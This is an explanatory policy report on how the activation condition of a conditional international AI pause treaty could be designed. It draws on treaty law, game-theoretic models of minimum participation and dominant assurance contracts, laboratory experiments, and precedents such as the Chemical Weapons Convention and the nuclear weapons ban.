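# The activation condition of a conditional international AI pause

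## What is an activation condition, and what must a good one do?

A conditional AI pause is an agreement in which states promise to stop developing the most advanced artificial intelligence for a time, but the promise binds none of them until enough states have made it. The activation condition, or trigger, specifies what participation counts as enough. It might require sixty ratifications, ratification by the United States and China, or ratification by states that together hold nine tenths of the world's AI chips.

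Proposals differ on what the parties would stop doing. In an open letter of March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that chipmakers stop producing chips capable of training new frontier models, perhaps for ten years. Two of them explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The same activation condition could trigger either obligation.

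News searches up to December 2026 found no state that has formally promised to pause if enough others do. According to Nautilus, the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The closest thing to a multilateral commitment may be the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which 18 heads of state and government had signed by November, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Its terms, as reported in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, cover independent testing, early warnings and emergency shutdowns, but not a pause.

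### Why make the promise conditional?

If a state pauses alone, its companies lose revenue, its armed forces and scientists go without whatever the next models would have brought them, and rivals that keep training may overtake it. It gains little safety in exchange, because harm from AI systems can cross borders, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

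The fear of being overtaken is open to dispute, at least for the country in the lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that if the United States slowed its own developers, it would slow China too. Chinese companies would have worse algorithms and models to steal, and weaker American models to distill, which means training their own models on the outputs. This seems right, but it applies only to the leader. A country in third or tenth place has few followers to slow, and even the leader would be relying on its rivals to slow down, without any promise from them to stop.

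A conditional promise commits a state to pause only if the others do too. Economists call this an assurance contract, a promise to contribute that binds only if enough others make the same promise. Many crowdfunding sites work this way and charge backers only if the project reaches its target. In a treaty, the clause that sets the target is called a minimum participation rule, and there is a body of theory on how its level affects who joins. Conditional promises also have some political appeal. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, rejects unilateral constraints on China but accepts the principle of reciprocal ones.

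### From signature to the day the pause binds

Treaties have long used such conditions, and the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, sets out the procedure. Arden, an imaginary state, has some large data centres and a government that worries about AI.

On 1 March 2027 Arden signs a pause treaty. The usual kind of signature signals an intention to join later and does not oblige Arden to pause. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party. It is uncertain how much this would forbid in the case of AI. A training run of ordinary size probably would not defeat the treaty's purpose, but a crash programme to finish a far larger model before the pause begins might.

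The next step is ratification, a state's formal consent to be bound. Arden's parliament approves the treaty and passes a law that lets the government shut down training runs. On 10 January 2028 the government deposits its instrument of ratification with the depositary, the state or official that receives ratifications and announces entry into force. The Secretary-General of the United Nations was the depositary for more than 500 treaties at the time of the handbook. Arden's ratification counts toward the trigger from the date of deposit.

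Arden is now an early signer, meaning it has committed itself before the activation condition holds. It can keep training models, subject to the Article 18 duty, but after ratification that duty lasts only if entry into force is not unduly delayed. A pause treaty with a very demanding trigger could therefore lose its only interim restraint before it takes effect. Arden could begin early through provisional application. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, for example, allowed a state to declare on ratifying that it would observe the central prohibition immediately. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can end provisional application at any time by notifying the depositary. But a state that applied an AI pause provisionally would face the original problem of pausing without the others.

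On 3 June 2029 the depositary receives the last ratification that the condition requires. Arden still does not have to stop, because most treaties add a waiting period, which can run from thirty days to twelve months according to the United Nations handbook. States use this time to finish their legislation, and the depositary uses it to notify them. If the period is ninety days, the treaty enters into force on 1 September 2029, two and a half years after Arden signed. From that day the pause binds only Arden and the other states that have ratified. A state that ratifies in 2031 is bound after it ratifies, and one that never ratifies remains free to train any model.

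Three further points of treaty law bear on the design of a trigger:

- The clause on entry into force applies from the moment negotiators adopt the text. It has to, since it governs events that happen before the rest of the treaty binds anyone.
- If a treaty has no such clause, the legal presumption is that every negotiating state must consent. The handbook adds that this presumption has never governed a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to get.
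- The activation condition need not coincide with the entry into force of the whole treaty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) contains a procedure for complaints between states that was to start only when ten parties had declared that they accepted it. A pause treaty could copy this, with inspections and reporting in force early and the duty to pause held back until a second, higher condition holds.

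### Units of computing power

Instead of counting states, some triggers measure AI compute, which is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS as a possible limit for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at that speed would reach the ceiling in just under 28 hours. To add up chips of different makes, analysts use the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Ten thousand chips that each do half the work of an H100 count as 5,000 H100-equivalents.

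A pause treaty can use a limit in FLOP to define which training runs the parties must stop, and a share of the world's H100-equivalents to define which states must join before that obligation takes effect. The FLOP limit has had far more attention, but there is still little agreement on where to set it. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulation at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand.

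### Conditional on participation, or on danger?

In writing about AI policy, "conditional" often refers instead to commitments that depend on what an AI model can do, regardless of how many other developers have made the same commitment. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, calls these "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to have them ready. In the primer's main example, the capability, or "tripwire", is advising a malicious actor so well that the actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. A developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain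 its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model, which in practice probably means pausing once tests show that the tripwire is near.

Scholefield and colleagues' proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty is conditional in the same sense. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to submit to audits by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would look inside the models at intervals during development. If they judged a model to pose an unacceptable risk, the treaty's parties would have to ensure that its development paused. The paper says that for the treaty to be effective, its parties "would need to include the US and China". Its recommendations do not include this requirement, nor do they specify a number of ratifications or share of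 compute that would bring the treaty into force.

A trigger can depend on what a model can do (a danger trigger) or on who has joined (a participation trigger). It is easy to check whether forty states have ratified, but judgements about whether a model is dangerous currently rest on thin evidence. Small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score considerably, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that current evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that does badly on a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions falls far short of helping a novice build a weapon. Others would instead require developers to produce positive evidence of safety. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability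 tests as the main trigger for a pause, arguing that tests cannot catch failures nobody has thought of. They prefer a fixed compute limit, although they concede that better algorithms will make any fixed limit out of date.

One treaty could contain both kinds of trigger. Under its first article, the treaty would enter into force ninety days after states with 80 percent of the world's AI compute had ratified it (condition P). Under its second, the parties would have to submit large training runs to joint inspection, and all of them would have to stop such runs if the inspectors found that a model had crossed a listed danger line (condition D). The duty to pause would then bind when P and D both held. If only P held, the parties would inspect and report but go on training. If only D held, there might be no joint inspectors to notice it, and no one would have a duty to act.

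That last case is the most worrying, because ratification takes years and a new model may take months. It is a reason to satisfy P early, while the danger still looks distant, and the if-then form may help with this. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never can accept the same commitment, the second group because they think it will require little of them beyond the testing. A plain conditional pause has no D, so the duty begins once P holds, whatever any inspector has found. Such a treaty is simpler and does not depend on the weak science of evaluation, but governments would have to accept the full burden of stopping on the basis of participation alone, so fewer may ratify.

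### What a good trigger must do

Participation triggers fall into four families, and existing treaties offer an example of each:

- A head count requires a certain number of states, each counting as one, as when the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court required sixty ratifications.
- A named-state requirement keeps the treaty out of force until listed states have ratified, as with the forty-four in an annex to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.
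- A weighted threshold counts each state by its share of some quantity, as when the terms of reference of the International Copper Study Group required states with at least 80 percent of trade in copper.
- A combination joins two or more of these, as in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which needed 55 parties and, among them, industrialised countries with at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

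The first test of an activation condition is whether it is measurable. Two governments that distrust each other should be able to look at the same evidence on the same day and agree on whether the condition holds. A head count is easy to measure, because the depositary only has to count the instruments it has received. A share of AI compute is harder, because somebody has to estimate how many chips of each kind every country has.

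A trigger should also be hard to manipulate. It fails if a government can easily set it off or hold it off without changing the real distribution of AI capacity, for instance by persuading a dozen small allies without data centres to ratify, or by registering its chips in a neighbour's name.

A good condition must also protect early signers. Before the trigger, Arden is safe because it has no duty to pause. Its exposure begins when the pause does, and depends on non-participant compute, the AI compute held by actors whom the pause does not bind. The condition has failed to protect Arden if outsiders have enough compute to overtake the parties or to build the systems that the parties gave up building. On the figures above, a single large cluster outside the treaty could pass a 10²⁵ FLOP ceiling in little more than a day. That alone would not put its owner ahead of states that had been training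 much larger models, so the amount of outside compute the parties can tolerate depends on how far ahead they were when they stopped.

A demanding condition makes early signers safer but is harder to meet. According to the United Nations handbook, requiring ratification by particular categories of state ensures that those with significant interests in the subject are parties from the outset, but it normally delays entry into force. How much delay is worth accepting depends on what the treaty requires of its members. The Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery of 1956 needed only two ratifications. That was enough because a state that abolishes slavery is in no great danger if its neighbour fails to. An AI pause is nearly the opposite, because a state that pauses may be in danger if others keep training. But a condition that is never met doesn't protect anyone. If the treaty requires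 95 percent of the world's AI compute and one unwilling state holds 6 percent, the treaty never takes effect, and every country goes on training, including Arden, which has ratified it.

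## How does a threshold change who joins?

A pause that lowers the risk of an AI disaster is what economists call a public good, because a state benefits from it whether or not it pauses too. Each government would therefore like to leave the pausing to others. Economists have studied how a minimum participation rule can overcome this problem, mostly in environmental treaties.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates two reasons for holding back. In his example, a dike six feet high would save a town from a flood, and anything lower would be useless. A resident may stay at home for lack of assurance, because he expects too few neighbours to turn up and his work to be wasted. Or he may free ride, because he expects enough neighbours to turn up to build the dike without him. If nobody starts work until enough people have gathered,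 nobody's work is wasted. But free riding stops only if each person believes that the dike will not be built without him.

### Ten equal states

Suppose that ten equal states are considering a pause with no threshold. Each state that pauses loses 3, and every state, paused or not, gains 1 for each state that pauses. If all ten pause, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. If none does, each gets 0. But a state's own pause adds 1 to its total and subtracts 3, so it does better by 2 if it trains rather than pauses, whatever the others do.

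Now suppose that the treaty binds nobody until four states have joined. With four members, each gets 4 − 3 = 1. If one of them leaves, the other three are released and everybody gets 0, so it stays. Each member is pivotal, meaning that its own decision settles whether there is a pause at all. A fifth state would not be pivotal. It already gets 4 from the others' restraint and would get only 5 − 3 = 2 by joining. (For this to hold after the pause has begun, the treaty must also lapse when membership falls below the threshold.)

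*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) derives the general rule. If a country loses c by pausing and each pause is worth b to every country, the smallest group that breaks even has c/b members, which is three in this example. For any threshold above that, the paper's model predicts a coalition of exactly the threshold size.

This leaves out the danger to early signers. Suppose each member also loses 0.5 for every state outside the pause, because those states may overtake it. With k members, each now gets k − 3 − 0.5(10 − k), or 1.5k − 8.

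| Members (k) | Each member, without exposure | Each member, with exposure | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 9 | 6 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | none |

A treaty with only four or five members would now leave them worse off than no treaty, so the lowest safe threshold rises to six. A seventh member would get 2.5 by staying and 6 by leaving, since the remaining six would still be bound. Membership therefore settles at six. This model does not support setting a low threshold in the hope that other states will join once the treaty is running.

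With a threshold of ten, every state gets 7 and none can free-ride, but any state can block the pause. In the model, no state has a reason to block it, since it would lose 7 by refusing to join. In practice, a government might refuse because it has miscalculated or because it wants to be paid for its consent.

A threshold of six has a different weakness, because it rewards states that refuse early. The four outsiders get 6 each and the six members get 1 each, so every state would rather be an outsider. McEvoy observes in *Not It* that most voluntary coalitions create this incentive because they do not need everyone to join. If four states can convincingly rule out joining, the pause takes effect only if all six of the others join.

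### Why would free riders agree to a threshold?

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, models agreements without an explicit threshold and finds that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. No third party can enforce a treaty between states, so each member must have an interest in staying. The result holds in both of his models. One determines the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders together. The other is an infinitely repeated game in which the members must have no reason to renegotiate a punishment once it is due.

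Later work in this tradition looks for stable coalitions, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) model ten players whose costs rise with the square of their effort. Members choose the effort that is best for them jointly. When one leaves, the others cut back somewhat but continue, so the deserter loses little. With the paper's payoffs, a member of a coalition of four would get about a tenth more by leaving, and only three players stay together. Under a minimum participation rule, a member who leaves loses far more, because the whole effort stops.

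States that hope to free-ride can still benefit from agreeing to a threshold. In the ten-state example, a state that expects to stay outside gets 6 if a threshold of six brings a treaty about, and 0 otherwise. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, model a three-stage game in which states choose the threshold themselves. They find that states settle on a binding threshold and that some but not all of them form a coalition. An earlier version of the paper concludes that all countries often agree on the rule even when some of them do not intend to sign. So if a hundred governments approved the text of a pause treaty's trigger, that would be weak evidence that they meant to ratify.

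States that do not know whether they will end up as members should prefer a higher threshold. McEvoy and colleagues assume that all players expect the same chance of being a member. On that assumption, a state in the ten-state example expects 3 from a threshold of six and 7 from a threshold of ten, so every state would vote for ten. Real governments usually have a fair idea of whether they will be members. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of delegates to climate negotiations, found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large membership requirements.

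### The fear that nobody else will ratify

Even at a threshold of ten, the model has a second equilibrium in which nobody ratifies. At a minimum, ratifying takes parliamentary time and starts a quarrel with the country's AI companies. If Arden expects the others not to ratify, it therefore has no reason to ratify either. If the others expect the same of Arden, they also stay out, and everyone's expectation turns out to be correct. Tabarrok points out that an ordinary assurance contract allows this outcome.

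Tabarrok proposes paying people who accept a contract if too few others accept it. An organiser offers the contract to N people and sets a threshold K. If fewer than K accept, each person who accepted receives a payment F. If K or more accept, each of them pays S and the organiser supplies a good worth V to everyone. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which S is $80 and V is $100. When K equals N, a person who accepts receives F if anyone else refuses and gains $20 if everyone accepts. Accepting is therefore the better choice whatever he believes about the others, which is why Tabarrok calls this a dominant assurance contract. If everyone accepts, the organiser does not pay F.

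A group of willing governments could copy this with a fund that pays early signers a bonus if the pause has not begun by a fixed date. The bonus must exceed the cost of ratifying. With a threshold of ten, each state in the example that ratified would then get 7 if all ratified and the bonus if they did not, compared with 0 for staying out. With a threshold of six, the fund would still rule out the equilibrium in which nobody ratifies, but it would not stop free riding, since Tabarrok's model predicts that exactly as many people accept as the threshold requires and the rest decline.

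The scheme works badly if the organiser misjudges what the good is worth. If S is greater than V, Tabarrok finds that K − 1 people accept, the contract fails and they all collect the bonus. A pause fund could fail in the same way if governments that privately think the pause is not worth its cost ratify for the payment, but only up to one short of the trigger. The best threshold and its chance of success also depend heavily on how uncertain the organiser is about other people's valuations. When Tabarrok spreads valuations evenly between 0 and 1, the most profitable contract for a large group requires about half of its members to accept and succeeds about half the time. When he clusters them around the middle, the best contract for a group of 100 requires everyone to accept and succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* makes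 the related criticism that such contracts cannot raise much money where it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some floor. It helps that governments are few and much studied, but they have a strong incentive to understate what a pause is worth to them if someone is offering to pay.

Laboratory tests have been favourable. Cato Unbound cites a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which the contracts increased the supply of public goods. Tabarrok, who invented the scheme and has worked with Cason and Zubrickas on further experiments, reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses work.

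### Thresholds in the laboratory

McEvoy and colleagues tested participation thresholds with 72 people, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round, the group voted on how many members a coalition would need. Each person then decided whether to join, seeing on screen how many others had joined or refused. Contributing cost 10, and in the basic version each contribution returned 4.5 to every group member.

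In half of the sessions every contribution counted, so the group earned most if all six joined. Coalitions formed in 85 percent of these rounds, and 95 percent of the time when the group had required six members. In the other sessions contributions beyond the third brought no return, so the best coalition had three members. Coalitions formed in only 47.5 percent of those rounds. Groups adopted the three-member requirement 59 times, and the coalition failed in 31 of those cases. In 18 of these failures, the person who blocked the coalition had voted for the three-member requirement.

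A coalition of three was profitable for its members. In the basic version, each member earned 13.5, compared with 10 if no coalition formed, but each outsider earned 23.5. McEvoy and colleagues attribute the refusals to inequality aversion: some people will give up money to avoid falling behind others. In their formula, a member's utility falls by a fixed amount for each person outside, the same form as the 0.5 loss in the ten-state example. The motives differ, since laboratory subjects resent outsiders and states may fear them, but in both cases a coalition that is profitable before this loss is counted can be too small for anyone to join.

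These results favour high thresholds, although 95 percent is surely too optimistic for a treaty, because the subjects could watch one another decide within a minute, had equal or nearly equal stakes and could try again in the next round. The threshold seems to have helped, since groups in the all-six sessions earned 87.5 percent of the maximum, compared with 60.5, 57.9 and 22 percent in three other experiments with similar incentives but no membership requirement.

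Dannenberg and colleagues tested what happens without a participation threshold, using 500 students in groups of ten. When the rules obliged members to do what was best for the coalition as a whole, an average of 3.50 people joined, close to the predicted three. Halving the obligation should in theory have attracted six members, but an average of only 3.22 joined. When members could each propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all, the average rose to 5.07, though the larger the coalition, the less its members demanded of themselves. A weaker pause may therefore fail to attract more states if they have no say in its terms. The published version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), concludes that voluntary coalitions do less for cooperation than arrangements that force everyone to take part.

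Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran an experiment on a different kind of threshold, the point at which climate change becomes catastrophic. When players knew where it lay, fear of crossing it made cooperation almost certain. Barrett explains in a theoretical paper that if avoiding the catastrophe is worth enough, the agreement enforces itself, since any state that defects brings the disaster on itself. In the experiment, uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made little difference, but uncertainty about the location of the threshold caused cooperation to collapse. Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), found a dividing line in the amount of this uncertainty, below which groups cooperated and above which they failed.

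Nobody knows where the corresponding danger threshold lies for AI, so fear of crossing it is unlikely to keep states in a pause. But negotiators can set a participation threshold at a known level in the treaty. This helps less if the threshold is a share of compute that nobody can measure well, because a state then can't tell whether its joining would meet the threshold. The follow-up gives some reason to think that moderate error would be tolerable, though it tested a natural threshold, not a legal one.

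### Few states, and very unequal ones

Barrett's pessimism concerns resources that many countries share. Only a few states have large amounts of AI compute, which should make agreement easier, but they are very unequal, and this changes the effect of a threshold. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) models unequal countries that choose the participation rule themselves. Requiring everyone to join would be efficient, but countries may settle on a minimum participation rule instead.

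Suppose one of the ten states, the leader, accounts for half the danger. Its pause is worth 5 to each state, and the other nine pauses are together worth 5. Losses from exposure divide in the same way, and the leader loses 8 by pausing because it has more to give up. If the nine smaller states pause without it, each gets 5 − 3 − 2.5 = −0.5, so they would all be better off with no treaty, even though nine of the ten states have joined. The leader gets 5 by staying out and 10 − 8 = 2 by joining, so it will join only if the pause fails without it. This is a reason to require its ratification, although doing so would also give it a veto.

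Inequality can also be a reason to let states commit to different things. In *Flexible Integration*, a paper on the European Union, Harstad finds that flexible cooperation is better when members differ greatly and each member's actions have little effect on the others. AI meets the first condition but probably not the second.

### When a member can cheat in secret

All these models assume that a state that joins will pause. McEvoy and colleagues' subjects contributed automatically once their coalition formed, and Tabarrok assumes that a court will enforce the contract. A government might ratify the agreement and keep training AI in a hidden data centre.

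Suppose that six states join the treaty and one of them cheats. It gets 5 from the others' restraint without pausing itself, while the five honest members fall to −0.5 each. The activation condition is still formally met. If inspectors catch the cheat and the treaty collapses, everyone gets 0. Each state gets 1 if all six are honest, so inspectors would have to catch cheats at least 80 percent of the time to make honesty the better choice. At a threshold of ten, an honest member gets 7 and an undetected cheat gets 9, so a detection rate of about 22 percent is enough. A higher threshold also leaves a margin for error. With seven members and one cheat, six states are still pausing and the honest ones still gain.

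Members may find it hard to organise better inspection themselves. Dannenberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which members could break their commitments and pay an outside enforcer to prevent this. Contrary to theory, enforcement financed by the members lowered the average supply of the public good.

### A prize for coming first

Unlike climate treaties, AI development may have a winner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is the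 enmity between teams. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with taking risks.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams face a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams face 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60 percent. If the two fully hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, their risk rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent. This is a problem for a trigger based on compute, because it requires states to reveal how much they have, and if the treaty then failed, they might race harder than before.

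In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can choose how careful to be but cannot stop, so the model gives no participation threshold of its own. It suggests two changes to the ten-state example. The first is to allow for the possibility that one capable outsider does most of the harm. If every member loses a further 5 whenever any state outside could finish first, a member's payoff becomes 1.5k − 13, and the lowest safe threshold rises from six to nine. Whether an outsider could finish first depends on how much compute it has.

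The other change is to what a state gets without a treaty. So far this has been 0, but a state in a race has some chance of winning. Suppose that two rivals are fully hostile, that each would win half the time and that victory is worth 20. A government that ignores the danger expects 10 from racing, which is more than the 7 it would get from a universal pause, so it will refuse to join at any threshold. A government that accepts that half of all victories would end in disaster, as in Armstrong and colleagues' two-team case, expects only 5 from racing and will join a universal pause.

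## Can the trigger be a number of states?

A minimum number of states is the simplest activation condition, since any government can check it against the depositary's public tally. Most multilateral treaties require one, according to the United Nations handbook, but the numbers vary widely. The agreement that set up the International Vaccine Institute needed three ratifications, and the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control needed forty. States could dispute whether a regional body such as the European Union counts in addition to its members, but drafters can settle that in a sentence, as in the UN convention of 2000 against organised crime, which says it does not.

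Requiring a large number of states also brings legitimacy. An AI pause may need this more than most treaties, because a pause agreed by a few leading countries could look like a way to keep everyone else behind. Negotiators can also require geographical spread. The agreement that founded the University for Peace in 1982 needed ten states from more than one continent to take effect.

Another advantage is that no single state can block the treaty unless the required number of states is close to the total. In 1922 France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States concluded a treaty on submarines and poison gas. It never entered into force because France refused to ratify it, for reasons unrelated to the article on gas, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. With a trigger of four, the other states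 could have gone ahead without France.

### Sixty-five states against chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary became the 65th country to ratify on 31 October 1996. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) noted that the only two countries that openly possessed chemical weapons, the United States and Russia, had not yet ratified.

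The treaty now had a known start date, 29 April 1997, and the Clinton administration used it to press the Senate to ratify. A State Department spokesman argued that prompt ratification would assure the United States a seat on the 41-member Executive Council, and that if it ratified late it would have to accept decisions made without it. The head of the US arms control agency warned that allies would have to restrict trade in American chemicals, which could cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

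The Senate approved the treaty in the last week and China ratified in the final days, but Russia did not ratify in time. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reports that the Russian parliament put off ratification because of the cost of destroying some 40,000 tons of chemical weapons, which correspondents estimated at about $5 billion. The convention therefore began with 87 parties but without Russia, which had one of the world's largest stockpiles. Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which other countries suspected of holding chemical weapons, were also outside. Russia joined later, but by the end of 1999 it was asking for more time to destroy the first 1 percent of its most dangerous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

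A head count of 65 states did eventually bring in both declared possessors. The treaty's trade restrictions and council seats probably helped, as did its destruction deadlines, which ran from April 1997 for every state and so left late joiners less time to comply. But both governments already supported the ban, so neither had to be persuaded that chemical weapons should go. SIPRI recounts that in talks between 1986 and 1991 they had begun to exchange detailed information on their stockpiles and had committed themselves to verified destruction.

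The early parties also did not take a great risk. RFE/RL observed that without Russia, the convention covered only countries that had no chemical weapons or had already pledged to destroy them. A party had to stop producing weapons at once, but it had two years to begin destroying them and ten to finish. It could also equip its troops with protective gear and ask for help if someone threatened it with gas. A country whose rivals have overtaken it in AI has no obvious equivalent of protective gear. Trade restrictions would be easier to copy, for example by refusing to sell AI chips to outsiders, but this would hurt outsiders only if the parties included the countries that make the chips.

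### Fifty states against nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had a similar clause but a very different result. It was to take effect 90 days after the fiftieth state joined (Kimball, *Ban Treaty Set to Enter Into Force*, 2020). Honduras became the fiftieth on 24 October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. The fifty included large countries such as Nigeria, Bangladesh and Mexico, and small ones such as Malta and Tuvalu. None of the nine nuclear-armed states had even signed the treaty (JURIST, *UN treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons passes threshold to enter into force*, 2020).

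Nearly six years later, the treaty has 75 parties. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, published by WPXI. A trigger based on the number of states evidently works much better when the states that matter most already want the treaty. AI currently looks more like the nuclear case, since the American and Chinese governments have both refused to slow development.

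### Two AI treaties with very low numbers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. From that day, each party would have to prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention. The parties would also undertake to negotiate an international agency to verify compliance, but the cap would apply even before the agency existed.

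A trigger of two states would make some sense if the two had to be the United States and China, but any two states could satisfy it. If Arden and a small neighbour ratify, Arden must stop training large models and stop using those it buys from abroad, while every country outside the treaty carries on. In the ten-state example with exposure, a treaty with two members leaves each of them at −5.

Arden could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but the withdrawal would take effect only after six months. In that time, a single outside cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOPS could perform almost 1,600 times as much computation as the cap allows for one system.

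The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, also has a low trigger. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. A later news search found no further ratifications, so the convention is still not in force.

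The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification cannot be one of the three required from member states. None of the EU's members has signed separately, which leaves 15 Council members among the signatories. If the EU counts toward the total of five, its ratification and those of Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay would be enough to bring the convention into force.

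Governments have been slow to reach even this small number. This convention has collected one ratification in just over two years, while the Chemical Weapons Convention collected 65 in less than four. Portfolio attributes the delay partly to the parliamentary approval and legal review that ratification often requires. It also gives a more political reason. Entry into force would start the work of a Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor what governments do, whereas signatories already enjoy the reputation of supporting the first binding AI treaty. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis the article reports, calls this "expressive hard law". Lowering the number therefore does not guarantee an early start if governments get much of what they want from signing.

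The delay makes little difference to the development of frontier models. According to the Council of Europe, the convention does not apply to national defence, nor to research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### Why a higher number does not solve the problem

A few states hold most of the world's AI compute, so almost any number of states can ratify without them. Suppose N states are eligible, h of them hold nearly all the compute, and the trigger is T ratifications. In the worst case, the other N − h states ratify first. The trigger then guarantees ratification by only T − (N − h) large holders, or by none if this figure is zero or negative.

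The United Nations has 193 members. If twenty of them held nearly all the compute, a trigger of 173 states could be met without any of the twenty. A trigger based only on number would have to be 192 to guarantee that at least one of the United States and China had joined. Guaranteeing both would require all 193, which would give every member, however small, a veto. The nuclear ban would have needed 185 ratifications from UN members to guarantee that it included at least one nuclear-armed state.

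This is a worst case, and a real coalition of 100 states would probably contain some with large data centres. But the states with the least to give up have the least reason to hesitate, so they are likely to join first, even if no government recruits token signatories. Some governments may also want an agreement before they have much to pause. European ministers called for a global AI safety agreement on 1 December 2026, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. At the same meeting, Germany's digital minister said that Europe needed to catch up with the leaders in advanced models. If all 27 EU countries ratified a pause and counted separately, they would supply more than half of the fifty ratifications that the nuclear ban required, while the countries leading in AI could still be outside the agreement.

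Reciprocal obligations, which older arms control used to protect a treaty's parties from outsiders, fit a small AI coalition badly. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, but several major parties declared that it bound them only toward other parties. They also reserved the right to reply in kind if another party or its allies used gas first. These terms suited gas because a state can use it on one enemy and withhold it from another, whereas a state that trains a powerful model to compete with outsiders also has that model in its dealings with members. A reciprocal pause would therefore have to release Arden altogether when an outsider raced ahead, and by then Arden might be far behind.

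### Can a treaty start small and build norms?

Supporters of a low number can reply that a treaty can be useful before it restrains the leading countries. It can first create inspectors, common definitions, a habit of reporting, and a stigma against states that stay outside. On this view, the treaty should not wait for the most powerful states, because they are the least likely to act.

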